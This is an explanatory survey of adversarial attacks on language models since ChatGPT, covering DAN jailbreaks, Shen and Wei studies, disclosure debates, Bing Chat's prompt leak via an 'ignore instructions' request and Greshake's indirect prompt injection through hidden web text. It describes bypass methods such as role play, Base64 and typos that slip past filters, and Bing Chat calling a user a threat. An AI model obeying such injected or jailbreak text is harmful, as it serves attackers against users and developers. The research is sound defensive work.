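# Adversarial attacks on large language models since the release of ChatGPT

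## Robustness before ChatGPT and the growth in users after it

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model fail by choosing its input. The attacker does not need to break into a computer, since the right picture, recording or passage of text is enough. An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. A model's robustness is how well it keeps to its intended behaviour under attack.

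Large language models are neural networks that produce text in response to text. OpenAI released one, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022. By then, researchers had studied adversarial examples for most of a decade, mainly in image classifiers, and had not solved the problem even there. Much of what they had learned also applies to language models, including how easily a defence can seem stronger than it is.

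### Adversarial examples in image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that a deep neural network can mislabel a picture after a change that a person can hardly see. They found the change by searching for whatever raised the network's error most. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one network. In the best-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Google's network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence when a faint pattern was added.

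The formal definition is short. Write x for the picture, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, y for its correct label, and f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. An adversarial example is the picture x + δ, where the change δ meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The number ε is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. For small colour pictures, researchers usually set it at 8/255. Colour values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, that the cap should be small enough for the correct label to stay the same. Without a cap, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the changed answer would not show a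 weakness in the classifier.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained why such small changes matter, starting with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n pixel values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε shifts the total by ε × m × n. Each value moves by only ε, but the total shift grows in proportion to n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their total grows only with about the square root of n. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, n is 3,072, and the attacker's changes shift the total roughly 55 times as far as random ones.

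Deep networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase the network's error, and then moves every value by ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the error of a network with parameters θ, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient, which lists how fast the error changes with each pixel value. The method computes this gradient only once. With a generous cap of 0.25 on the change to each pixel, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits. The method needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the model's weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs.

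The obvious remedy is to put adversarial examples into the training data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, and the error on the altered digits fell to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the remedy into a general recipe, now called adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average error. Theirs looks for the parameters with the lowest average error after an attacker has done the worst that the cap allows:

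minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is again the error. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. To approximate the maximum, the trainer takes many small gradient steps in place of one large one, and after each step pulls the picture back within the cap. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the resulting network gave the correct label for 46% of pictures under attack. Mądry and colleagues concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach".

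The top model on the RobustBench ranking, from March 2021, labelled 66.56% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack. The best score was roughly the same when ChatGPT appeared, and later gains have been small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it from 71% to 74%, and the best model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75.28%. Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The leading model in *VanillaBench* labels 93.6% of them correctly, against 99.5% for the best undefended model.

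Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, because some of the altered pictures no longer fit their original label. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small study that humans would score only about 90% on the whole test. They calculated that matching this human score with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips, even though the test uses tiny pictures, only ten labels and a cap on how much the attacker can change each picture.

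Researchers also learned during the decade to distrust their own defences. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and observed that it was often unclear which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks work badly. For example, a defence can hide the gradient that an attacker follows without removing the adversarial examples. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, are a better test. They broke several defences that had seemed strong, including some whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A measured robustness score is therefore only an upper bound, because another attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

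### Training a chat model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers make a chat model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is poor, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more likely. After enough of this, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a recipe, a legal brief or a racist tirade, since the data contained all of these. It has no particular tendency to answer questions, and may well follow a question with more questions.

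In the second stage, developers fine-tune the pretrained model on selected data to make it a helpful and harmless chatbot (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). People write examples of good replies, or compare two replies and pick the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give replies like the ones they wrote or picked. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

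Safety training changes what a model tends to say but does not reliably remove what it learned earlier. Rando and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", the attempt to delete knowledge from a trained model, which often found that information a model no longer produced was still present in its parameters. A refusal is therefore a learned behavior, and the training examples can cover only a small share of the ways people might phrase a request.

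When someone types a message to a chat model, the surrounding software joins it into one long sequence with the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any web page or document the model has to deal with. Special markers show where each part begins, and the model is trained to give the developer's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the same network processes all of it in the same way. Because there is no separate channel for commands, the model has to infer from the text which passages are commands and which are only material to summarise, and a text can mislead it.

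### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often confuse two kinds of attack, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and coaxes a chatbot into producing output that the developer wanted to rule out for everybody, such as an explanation of how to build a bomb. The user is instead the victim in indirect prompt injection, which became widely known with Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. For example, a sentence in an incoming email might get an assistant that manages a person's email to forward private messages to a stranger. A model that refuses every harmful request may still do this, because forwarding a message is an ordinary task for an email assistant.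 The problem is that the instruction came from the attacker. The two attacks can overlap, as when an injected text also contains a jailbreak.

Neither jailbreaking nor prompt injection fits the definition of an adversarial attack used in image classification. That definition capped the change to an image at ε, which made sense because the correct answer depended on the picture. Instructions for a bomb are unacceptable whatever the question was, so, as Rando and colleagues explain, there is no natural limit on what the attacker may send, and an attack can be a single line or a very long conversation. Success is also harder to judge. A program can check whether a label is wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers now commonly use a second language model to classify responses, which may be mistaken or open to attack. Prompt injection is easier to score because researchers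 can check whether the attacker's intended action, such as sending an email, took place.

Gradient-based attacks are also harder to apply to text than to images. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly but can only replace a word with a different one, so the gradient is a much poorer guide. Automated attacks had long outperformed manual ones on images, but Rando and colleagues found that manual attacks on language models, often in the form of role-play or persuasion, still beat the automated methods of the time.

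Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier must answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for one of a cat, whereas a chat model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. This seems a serious difficulty, because a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists and nurses.

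Attacks on language models predate ChatGPT. In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short trigger phrases, mostly nonsense to humans, that caused a failure when placed in front of almost any input. One such phrase made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write racist text. The method adapted the image attack to text, with the important addition that an attacker could reuse one phrase across many inputs.

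The other early line of attack needed no mathematics. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed publicly that a user could make GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind many early writing tools, abandon its developer's instructions by telling it in plain English to ignore them. Within days the programmer Simon Willison had named the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which a website visitor types a database command into a form meant for something such as a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. They could not do this with a model that receives both as one stream. Few people outside the field took much notice, since the affected programs had few users.

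### How many people used ChatGPT

ChatGPT's user base grew quickly after its launch, though the speed is less certain than the usual account suggests. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reports one million users within five days. The most widely repeated figure came from analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Inquirer Business, 2023) reports that they estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after the launch, and considered this the fastest growth of any consumer application in history. They relied on data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic without access to the sites' own data, and which also put the average at about 13 million unique visitors a day.

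At about the same time, the New York Times reported much lower numbers. It cited two people with knowledge of the figures, who put ChatGPT at more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison (2023) judged this far more reliable than the 100 million, because Similarweb relies on data from some browser extensions. The objection is sound. Anonymous sources have their own weaknesses, and "users" without a period could mean several things, but these sources at least claimed to know the company's own count. The Times's figure for daily visits is also less than half of Similarweb's figure for daily visitors. Visits should be the larger number, since one visitor can make several in a day, so both figures cannot be right for the same weeks. It is safe to say that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users by early February 2023, and that 100 million is an outside estimate, probably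 on the high side.

OpenAI's public figures count weekly users. *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* (Brady, 2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced 100 million weekly users on 6 November 2023. This is a larger claim than UBS's figure of 100 million monthly users, because a monthly count includes everyone who used the service in a given week plus those who came only in the other weeks. The matching numbers therefore do not mean that ChatGPT's use stayed flat for most of 2023.

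The number of weekly users then rose to 700 million in 2025, according to a figure OpenAI gave with a study of how people use ChatGPT. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the count passed 900 million in February 2026 and had reached about 1.2 billion by early December. OpenAI also celebrated a billion active users in the summer of 2026, but that figure covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex, as CTV News noted.

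Companies have reasons to publish flattering numbers, so an outside estimate is a useful check. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* reports that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated the ChatGPT app had one billion monthly users in May 2026. This estimate is of the same order as OpenAI's weekly count, though it is monthly and covers only the app.

### Why a low failure rate is not enough

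With this many users, even rare failures happen many times a day. Suppose a model gives a seriously wrong or forbidden answer in one visit out of 10,000. At 13 million visitors a day, each making one visit, there would be 1,300 failures a day. With the New York Times figure of five million visits, there would be 500. At 1.2 billion users a week, each visiting only once, there would be 120,000 a week, or about 17,000 a day. Yet a developer who tested the same model on 1,000 typical conversations would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A public release on this scale is therefore a far larger test than any laboratory can run beforehand.

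The calculation assumes that failures occur at random, as they would in ordinary use. An attacker tries one wording after another, keeping those that partly work and dropping the rest. Even an attacker who learned nothing from earlier attempts, and had the same one-in-10,000 chance each time, would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts, which a simple script can send. Once a wording works, the one-in-10,000 rate no longer applies, because the attacker can send the same text again, and so can anyone else who finds it on a forum. The text may sometimes fail because chat models vary their replies, and the developer may eventually block it. Until then, its attack success rate, the share of attempts on which it works, might be 50% or 90%, while the model's average failure rate across all use hardly changes.

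Image researchers had already measured the same problem. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise added, using changes no larger than those in their attack. This gave little or no protection. One network still got 86.2% of the crafted images wrong and the other 90.4%, against 89.4% for a network with no such training. Random noise almost never points in the one direction that causes the errors, so a network can learn to handle noise without becoming any safer from attack. High accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a model is robust either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes classifiers with better-than-human accuracy that an adversary can often reduce to the level of random guessing.

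In 2025, Rando and colleagues applied the distinction between average-case and worst-case failures to language models. They granted that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones, and that developers might be making progress against average-case failures. But they thought the field had "barely improved" on the worst case, meaning what a determined attacker can still obtain, and that most models would still produce harmful text under attack.

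## Jailbreak prompts written by ChatGPT users, from December 2022

Within a day of ChatGPT's launch, users had found ways around its refusals. They needed no programming skill, because they could do it through ordinary conversation. By the first weekend, users had turned this into a game. In *A new AI game*, Willison (2022) told readers to ask ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, wait for it to refuse, and then talk it into answering. Starting with a blunt request made the game harder because the refusal stayed in the conversation. Players could still win by presenting the request as fiction, for example by asking what the villains of a novel might do.

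Willison noticed that people were already calling this "jailbreaking", a term from mobile phones. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* compared it to unlocking an iPhone to run apps that Apple has not approved. Willison suspected that nobody could fix the problem, because a model that predicts the next word has no mechanism for enforcing an absolute rule.

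### DAN and OpenAI's patches

In mid-December a college student posted the best-known jailbreak on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. His prompt asked ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who had none of ChatGPT's rules, and to give DAN's answer next to its normal one. The student, who posted as walkerspider, told Getahun (2023) in an interview for *Breaking ChatGPT* that he had spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt. Other people on the forum were making "evil" versions of the chatbot, and he wanted a neutral one that ignored the restrictions, some of which he thought blocked harmless content.

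The post rose to the top of the forum, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. But walkerspider may not have been first. Kotaku published one of his exchanges, in which DAN gives the date as 14 December, but Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide to another user, Seabout, on 15 December.

DAN's answers included jokes, offensive statements and fabrications. In one, ChatGPT described Hitler as "a product of his time". In others, it falsely claimed that it could read human thoughts or access the internet. This kind of jailbreak made the model more willing to answer without making its answers more accurate.

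DAN 2.0 appeared on 16 December, and users then found that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. Know Your Meme dates a crackdown by OpenAI to around 9 January 2023, when DAN 3.0 came out. On 4 February a user called SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0, which added a punishment for refusing. DAN now had 35 "tokens" (points, not pieces of text), would lose four for each refusal, and would die when they ran out. The software did not keep count of these points. SessionGloomy thought the threat scared ChatGPT into submission, but ChatGPT more likely obeyed because obedience is the natural next line in a story about a character who must obey to survive. On 6 February, forum users were asking whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to react to the name DAN.

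OpenAI was training ChatGPT to resist such prompts. According to an inside account quoted in Willison (2023), OpenAI had updated the model several times since November. Its researchers had one chatbot write attacks on another and added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. They called this adversarial training, a term also used for image classifiers. But because users can type anything, OpenAI could train only on attacks that its chatbots or users had already found, and hope that the model would also learn to resist others.

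### What Shen and colleagues measured

DAN was soon one jailbreak among hundreds. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord chat servers and three websites, and in two public datasets. Users of these sources had labelled 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks, so the labels were fairly trustworthy.

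Most of the people involved were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and the most active shared 36 jailbreaks in 250 days. Fortune (2023) profiled another enthusiast, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who treated each refusal as a puzzle and ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked.

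Shen and colleagues grouped jailbreaks with similar wording into 131 families, only 11 of which had nine or more members. The earliest and most widely spread family consisted of the original DAN and its close variants. Prompts in other families told the model that it was in a special developer mode, set the request in a fictional world, or asked for a second character who always contradicted the first. Jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as ordinary prompts, but length had no statistically significant effect on success.

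To measure success, the researchers listed 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out, from fraud to legal advice, and had GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, write 30 questions for each. They then combined these 390 questions with 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families, and asked every combination five times. That made 107,250 test prompts. An answer counted as a success only if it dealt with the question, so a general description of malicious software did not count when the question was how to write some. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

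| Model | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 44.2 | 68.5 | 99.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8 | 55.5 | 91.0 |
| ChatGLM | 59.7 | 68.1 | 97.3 |
| Dolly | 85.7 | 87.0 | 93.9 |
| Vicuna | 47.7 | 65.6 | 95.0 |

The high rates in the first column mostly reflect the choice of questions. For example, OpenAI's policy prohibited help with political lobbying, but GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of those questions without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made a much clearer difference where the model normally refused. On fraud, GPT-3.5 answered 0.7% of questions without a jailbreak, 63.2% with an average jailbreak and all of them with the best one. Attackers hardly needed a jailbreak for Dolly, which was not trained with human feedback.

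Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. If anything, the data understate how long such prompts circulated, because the earliest member of the DAN family that Shen and colleagues found dates from 8 January 2023, more than three weeks after the first posts on Reddit.

The average success rate of these prompts against GPT-3.5 barely changed between the March and June 2023 versions, from 68.5% to 67.1%, but fell to 10.3% against the version of 6 November. Shen and colleagues retried the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and the model still refused. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the jailbreak text regardless of the question.

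A safeguard of that kind is easy to evade by editing the prompt. When the researchers added random typos to a tenth of the words, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Paraphrasing by another language model also worked, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten attempts. The November update therefore stopped people who copied an old prompt word for word but was much less effective against anyone who edited it.

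### Two proposed causes

Shen and colleagues showed that these prompts worked but did not show why. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes, both resulting from how developers train chat models.

They called the first "competing objectives". A chat model's training rewards it for predicting text well, for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two. Suppose a model has been trained never to reveal how a film ends, and a user asks for the ending and tells the model to begin its reply by cheerfully agreeing. The model's training favours following the instruction about the opening, which is harmless in itself. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely, because people in its training text who have just agreed enthusiastically seldom decline in the next sentence. The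 DAN prompts work partly in this way, by giving many detailed instructions and requiring a fixed label at the start of each answer.

The second cause is "mismatched generalisation". Safety training covers far less ground than pretraining, so a model may be able to handle a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Base64, for example, is a standard code for writing data in plain characters, in which "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". A model that has seen enough Base64 on the internet can read a question written in it. If our imaginary model was trained on refusals only in ordinary language, it may understand the question about the film in Base64 and answer it without applying the rule.

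Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red teaming, which is authorised testing that tries to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The requests were hard to get answered because the companies had used such examples in safety training. The researchers read each reply and recorded whether the model had refused, had answered on topic, or had done neither clearly.

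The controls support the first cause, though the numbers are small. When GPT-4 had to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, it answered seven of the 32 requests (22%). When the required opening was only "Hello!", it answered two, and with no attack it answered one. Another attack forbade the phrases that refusals usually contain, and GPT-4 answered a quarter of the requests. When the researchers reversed those rules, it answered none.

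The strongest evidence for the second cause is that GPT-4, the more capable model, was more vulnerable to Base64 requests because it could understand them. It answered 34% of the requests when both question and answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% and gave unclear replies to 91%, apparently because it could not decode the text.

Attacks that combined techniques worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4, and another succeeded on 84% with Claude. A popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat succeeded on 75% with GPT-4 but never with Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. As a side effect, Claude also refused a harmless question when it came inside one of the role-play prompts. Even so, for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on Claude and at least one worked on GPT-4. The researchers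 then tried three of the best attacks on 317 new requests that neither model would answer when asked directly. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and on 99% with Claude.

Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not prevent jailbreaks, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the models they protect. For instance, a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot block a dangerous answer written in it.

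The researchers' account is plausible and often repeated, but incomplete. They acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 and Claude. Their controls show that the wording of an attack matters, but not what happens inside the model. They also scored answers only on whether they were on topic. The answers often seemed accurate to them, but a wrong answer that sounded expert would have counted equally. The two causes they proposed suggest what kinds of prompt to try, but do not predict how well a given prompt will work on a given model.

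*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this account a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for such failures as still "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines mismatched generalisation in particular, using attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time.

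Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed a different mechanism in 2026, which they call role confusion. They found that models judge where a passage came from largely by its style, so a user's text can pass for the model's own reasoning if it is written in the same style (Willison, 2026). When the researchers rewrote such attacks in another style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Neither of the causes proposed in 2023 predicts such a large effect from style alone, although the effect could perhaps count as another gap in what safety training covers.

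### Whether to publish a jailbreak

The DAN makers shared their prompts freely, mostly for fun. SessionGloomy told Getahun that the aim was to see whether the prompt could get past the filters and how popular the post would be. The makers Getahun interviewed generally accepted that some filters should exist but thought OpenAI's had become too restrictive.

Others made more serious arguments for publishing. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users were helping OpenAI build its guardrails by supplying examples. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argued that the public should know how easily someone could turn ChatGPT into a source of hate speech, since many bigots would like to mass-produce it.

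The objection to publishing jailbreaks is that anyone can then copy them, without the time and ingenuity that finding them may have taken. Shen and colleagues chose to study public prompts partly for this reason. Their results also weaken the claim that publishing jailbreaks gets them fixed quickly. The best-known families of prompts worked about as well in June 2023 as in March, although anyone at OpenAI could have read them on Reddit.

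However, secrecy did not necessarily make anyone safer. A jailbreak that circulates only among people who want to use it is worse for the developer than one on a public forum. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, perhaps because Discord users had asked one another in comments not to share the prompts publicly, so that they would escape detection and keep working.

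Academic researchers also differed in how much they published. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic of their results before publication and left out the prompts for their strongest attacks, describing only how they worked. Shen and colleagues also notified the companies concerned, though only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper, and they released their whole collection of prompts to help others build defences. The release is easier to defend because the prompts were already public, but it put material from 14 scattered sources in one place at a time when the first automated attacks were making it possible to generate new jailbreaks by computer.

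Jailbreaks became more dangerous as models became more capable. In 2023 a typical jailbreak produced an offensive opinion or a crude recipe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram was training members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and to plan attacks. They argue that a powerful jailbreak is no longer safe to post on social media before the developer has fixed it.

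They prefer the practice in computer security, where the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately, waits a few months for a repair, and then publishes. But they found few ways to do this for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks that gave help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms covered even flaws that it had already fixed. Anthropic had opened a separate channel for cyberattacks that required no such agreement, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests. He enclosed evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

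Google argued that a reporting programme is the wrong tool because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave replied that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The disagreement matters because a waiting period makes sense only if the developer can use it to fix the flaw. The November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 partly supports both sides, because OpenAI stopped most of the known prompts but slightly altered copies got through.

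Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, was the best-known advocate of publishing jailbreaks. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, along with a $500,000 red-teaming challenge. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny announced a jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it privately. He also turned down a challenge from Anthropic, according to *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a Latent Space podcast episode whose introduction describes his group of 28 hackers as "obsessed with radical transparency".

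In July 2026 Pliny instead said that he had a universal technique and was withholding it, and alluded to the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak the month before. Nobody else can test the technique because he has not released it, but his claim is plausible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Withholding the technique keeps it from people who would only copy it, but developers cannot defend against it unless he tells them how it works.

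## Bing Chat and instructions hidden in web pages, 2023

At the start of 2023 ChatGPT worked only from its training and what the user typed, so only a user could attack it. Microsoft then connected a similar model to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview with a waiting list, and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks. Its chat feature, which became known as Bing Chat, searched the web, read what it found and answered questions. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released under that name five weeks after the new Bing launched.

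### The confidential instructions

Bing Chat began every conversation with instructions from its developer that the user could not see. On 8 February, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got it to reveal them by telling it to ignore its instructions and write out the beginning of the document. The model could copy the instructions because they were part of its input, like any other text. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), they included the chatbot's code name, Sydney, and prohibited it from disclosing that name. They also required it to decline requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people.

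The next day another student, Marvin von Hagen, used a different method to obtain the same list, posing as a developer at OpenAI. This suggested that the list was real, because a chat model can easily invent a plausible list of rules but is unlikely to invent the same one twice. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the list was genuine. Liu's original wording had stopped working by 10 February. He guessed that Microsoft had only adjusted a filter, and he soon found another method.

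The leak embarrassed Microsoft but did little harm, since the rules contained no passwords or personal data. Still, it gave developers a reason to keep secrets out of a model's instructions.

### Hostile replies and the limit on conversation length

Meanwhile, Bing Chat behaved strangely with people who had not tried to uncover its rules. The technology newsletter Stratechery mentions a widely shared exchange in which Bing Chat insisted that the year was 2022 and that the second *Avatar* film had not come out. Another conversation ended with the chatbot comparing an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

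The best-known case came on 16 February, when the New York Times published *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a column by its technology writer Kevin Roose (2023). Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told him it loved him. It left him "even frightened", as Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune. A week earlier, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. Willison wrote in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) that his page collecting some of the chatbot's oddest replies had drawn more than a million visitors.

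Press reports often treated these incidents as one story. For example, OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) described researchers and journalists getting the chatbot to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused. Liu and von Hagen, however, successfully attacked the chatbot with messages designed to override the developer's instructions. The mistake about the year was an ordinary failure with no attacker involved. Roose's case is less clear-cut, because few people spend two hours testing what a search engine will say about itself. But it belongs mainly with the erratic behaviour, since he was exploring the product and not trying to make it declare its love.

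An essay in the AI Incident Database compares his conversation to improvised theatre, in which actors accept and build on whatever premise their partner offers. A chat model similarly continues the text so far in a likely direction, and a long, intimate conversation with a chatbot suggests a familiar kind of story. This explanation is plausible, and it doesn't require an attacker or a model that has feelings.

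Microsoft gave a similar explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. The company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in an unintended tone. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Microsoft added that most users would never see this, and that 71% of users had given the answers a thumbs up. Each reply also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a hostile reply makes further hostility more likely.

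On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new session, which cleared the earlier text. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

The limit did not last long because many users wanted longer chats. TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions* quotes a Microsoft post from four days later that described the cap as a response to "a handful of cases" and raised it to six turns. By 1 June, the limit was 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

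Capping conversation length was a sensible response to behaviour that got worse over time, but it offered little protection against prompt injection, which can work in a single message.

In another episode, text on a web page, and not simply a long chat, changed how Bing Chat treated a user. When von Hagen asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it searched the web and found his tweet about its rules. It then called him a "potential threat" and told him that its rules mattered more than not harming him. Von Hagen had not written the tweet to provoke this, but an attacker could try to cause such a change on purpose.

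### How a web page can give a model instructions

A team of security researchers that included Kai Greshake described how to do this in a paper they first published in February 2023 and expanded in May, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023). They called the attack indirect prompt injection. It has four steps:

1. The attacker writes an instruction somewhere a model may read it, such as a web page, an email or the documentation of a piece of software. The text can be invisible to people, for example because its font size is zero.
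2. A user asks an innocent question, such as when Albert Einstein was born.
3. The software around the model fetches the page and adds its text to the sequence that already contains the developer's rules and the user's question.
4. The model predicts how the whole sequence should continue. If the attacker's passage reads like a command, the likely continuation is to carry it out, and the user receives an answer that serves the attacker.

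The attacker needs no access to the user's computer or to the model. As Greshake told Vice, the attacker does not even have to control the website, because a comment on someone else's page may be enough.

The hidden text on the page can also be short. In one test, the hidden passage contained only an instruction to search for a certain keyword, which led the model to a second set of instructions. The user would never see the second set, so it could be as long and blatant as the attacker liked. The attack worked even though the first passage made up only 1.8% of the model's input.

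### What the researchers tested

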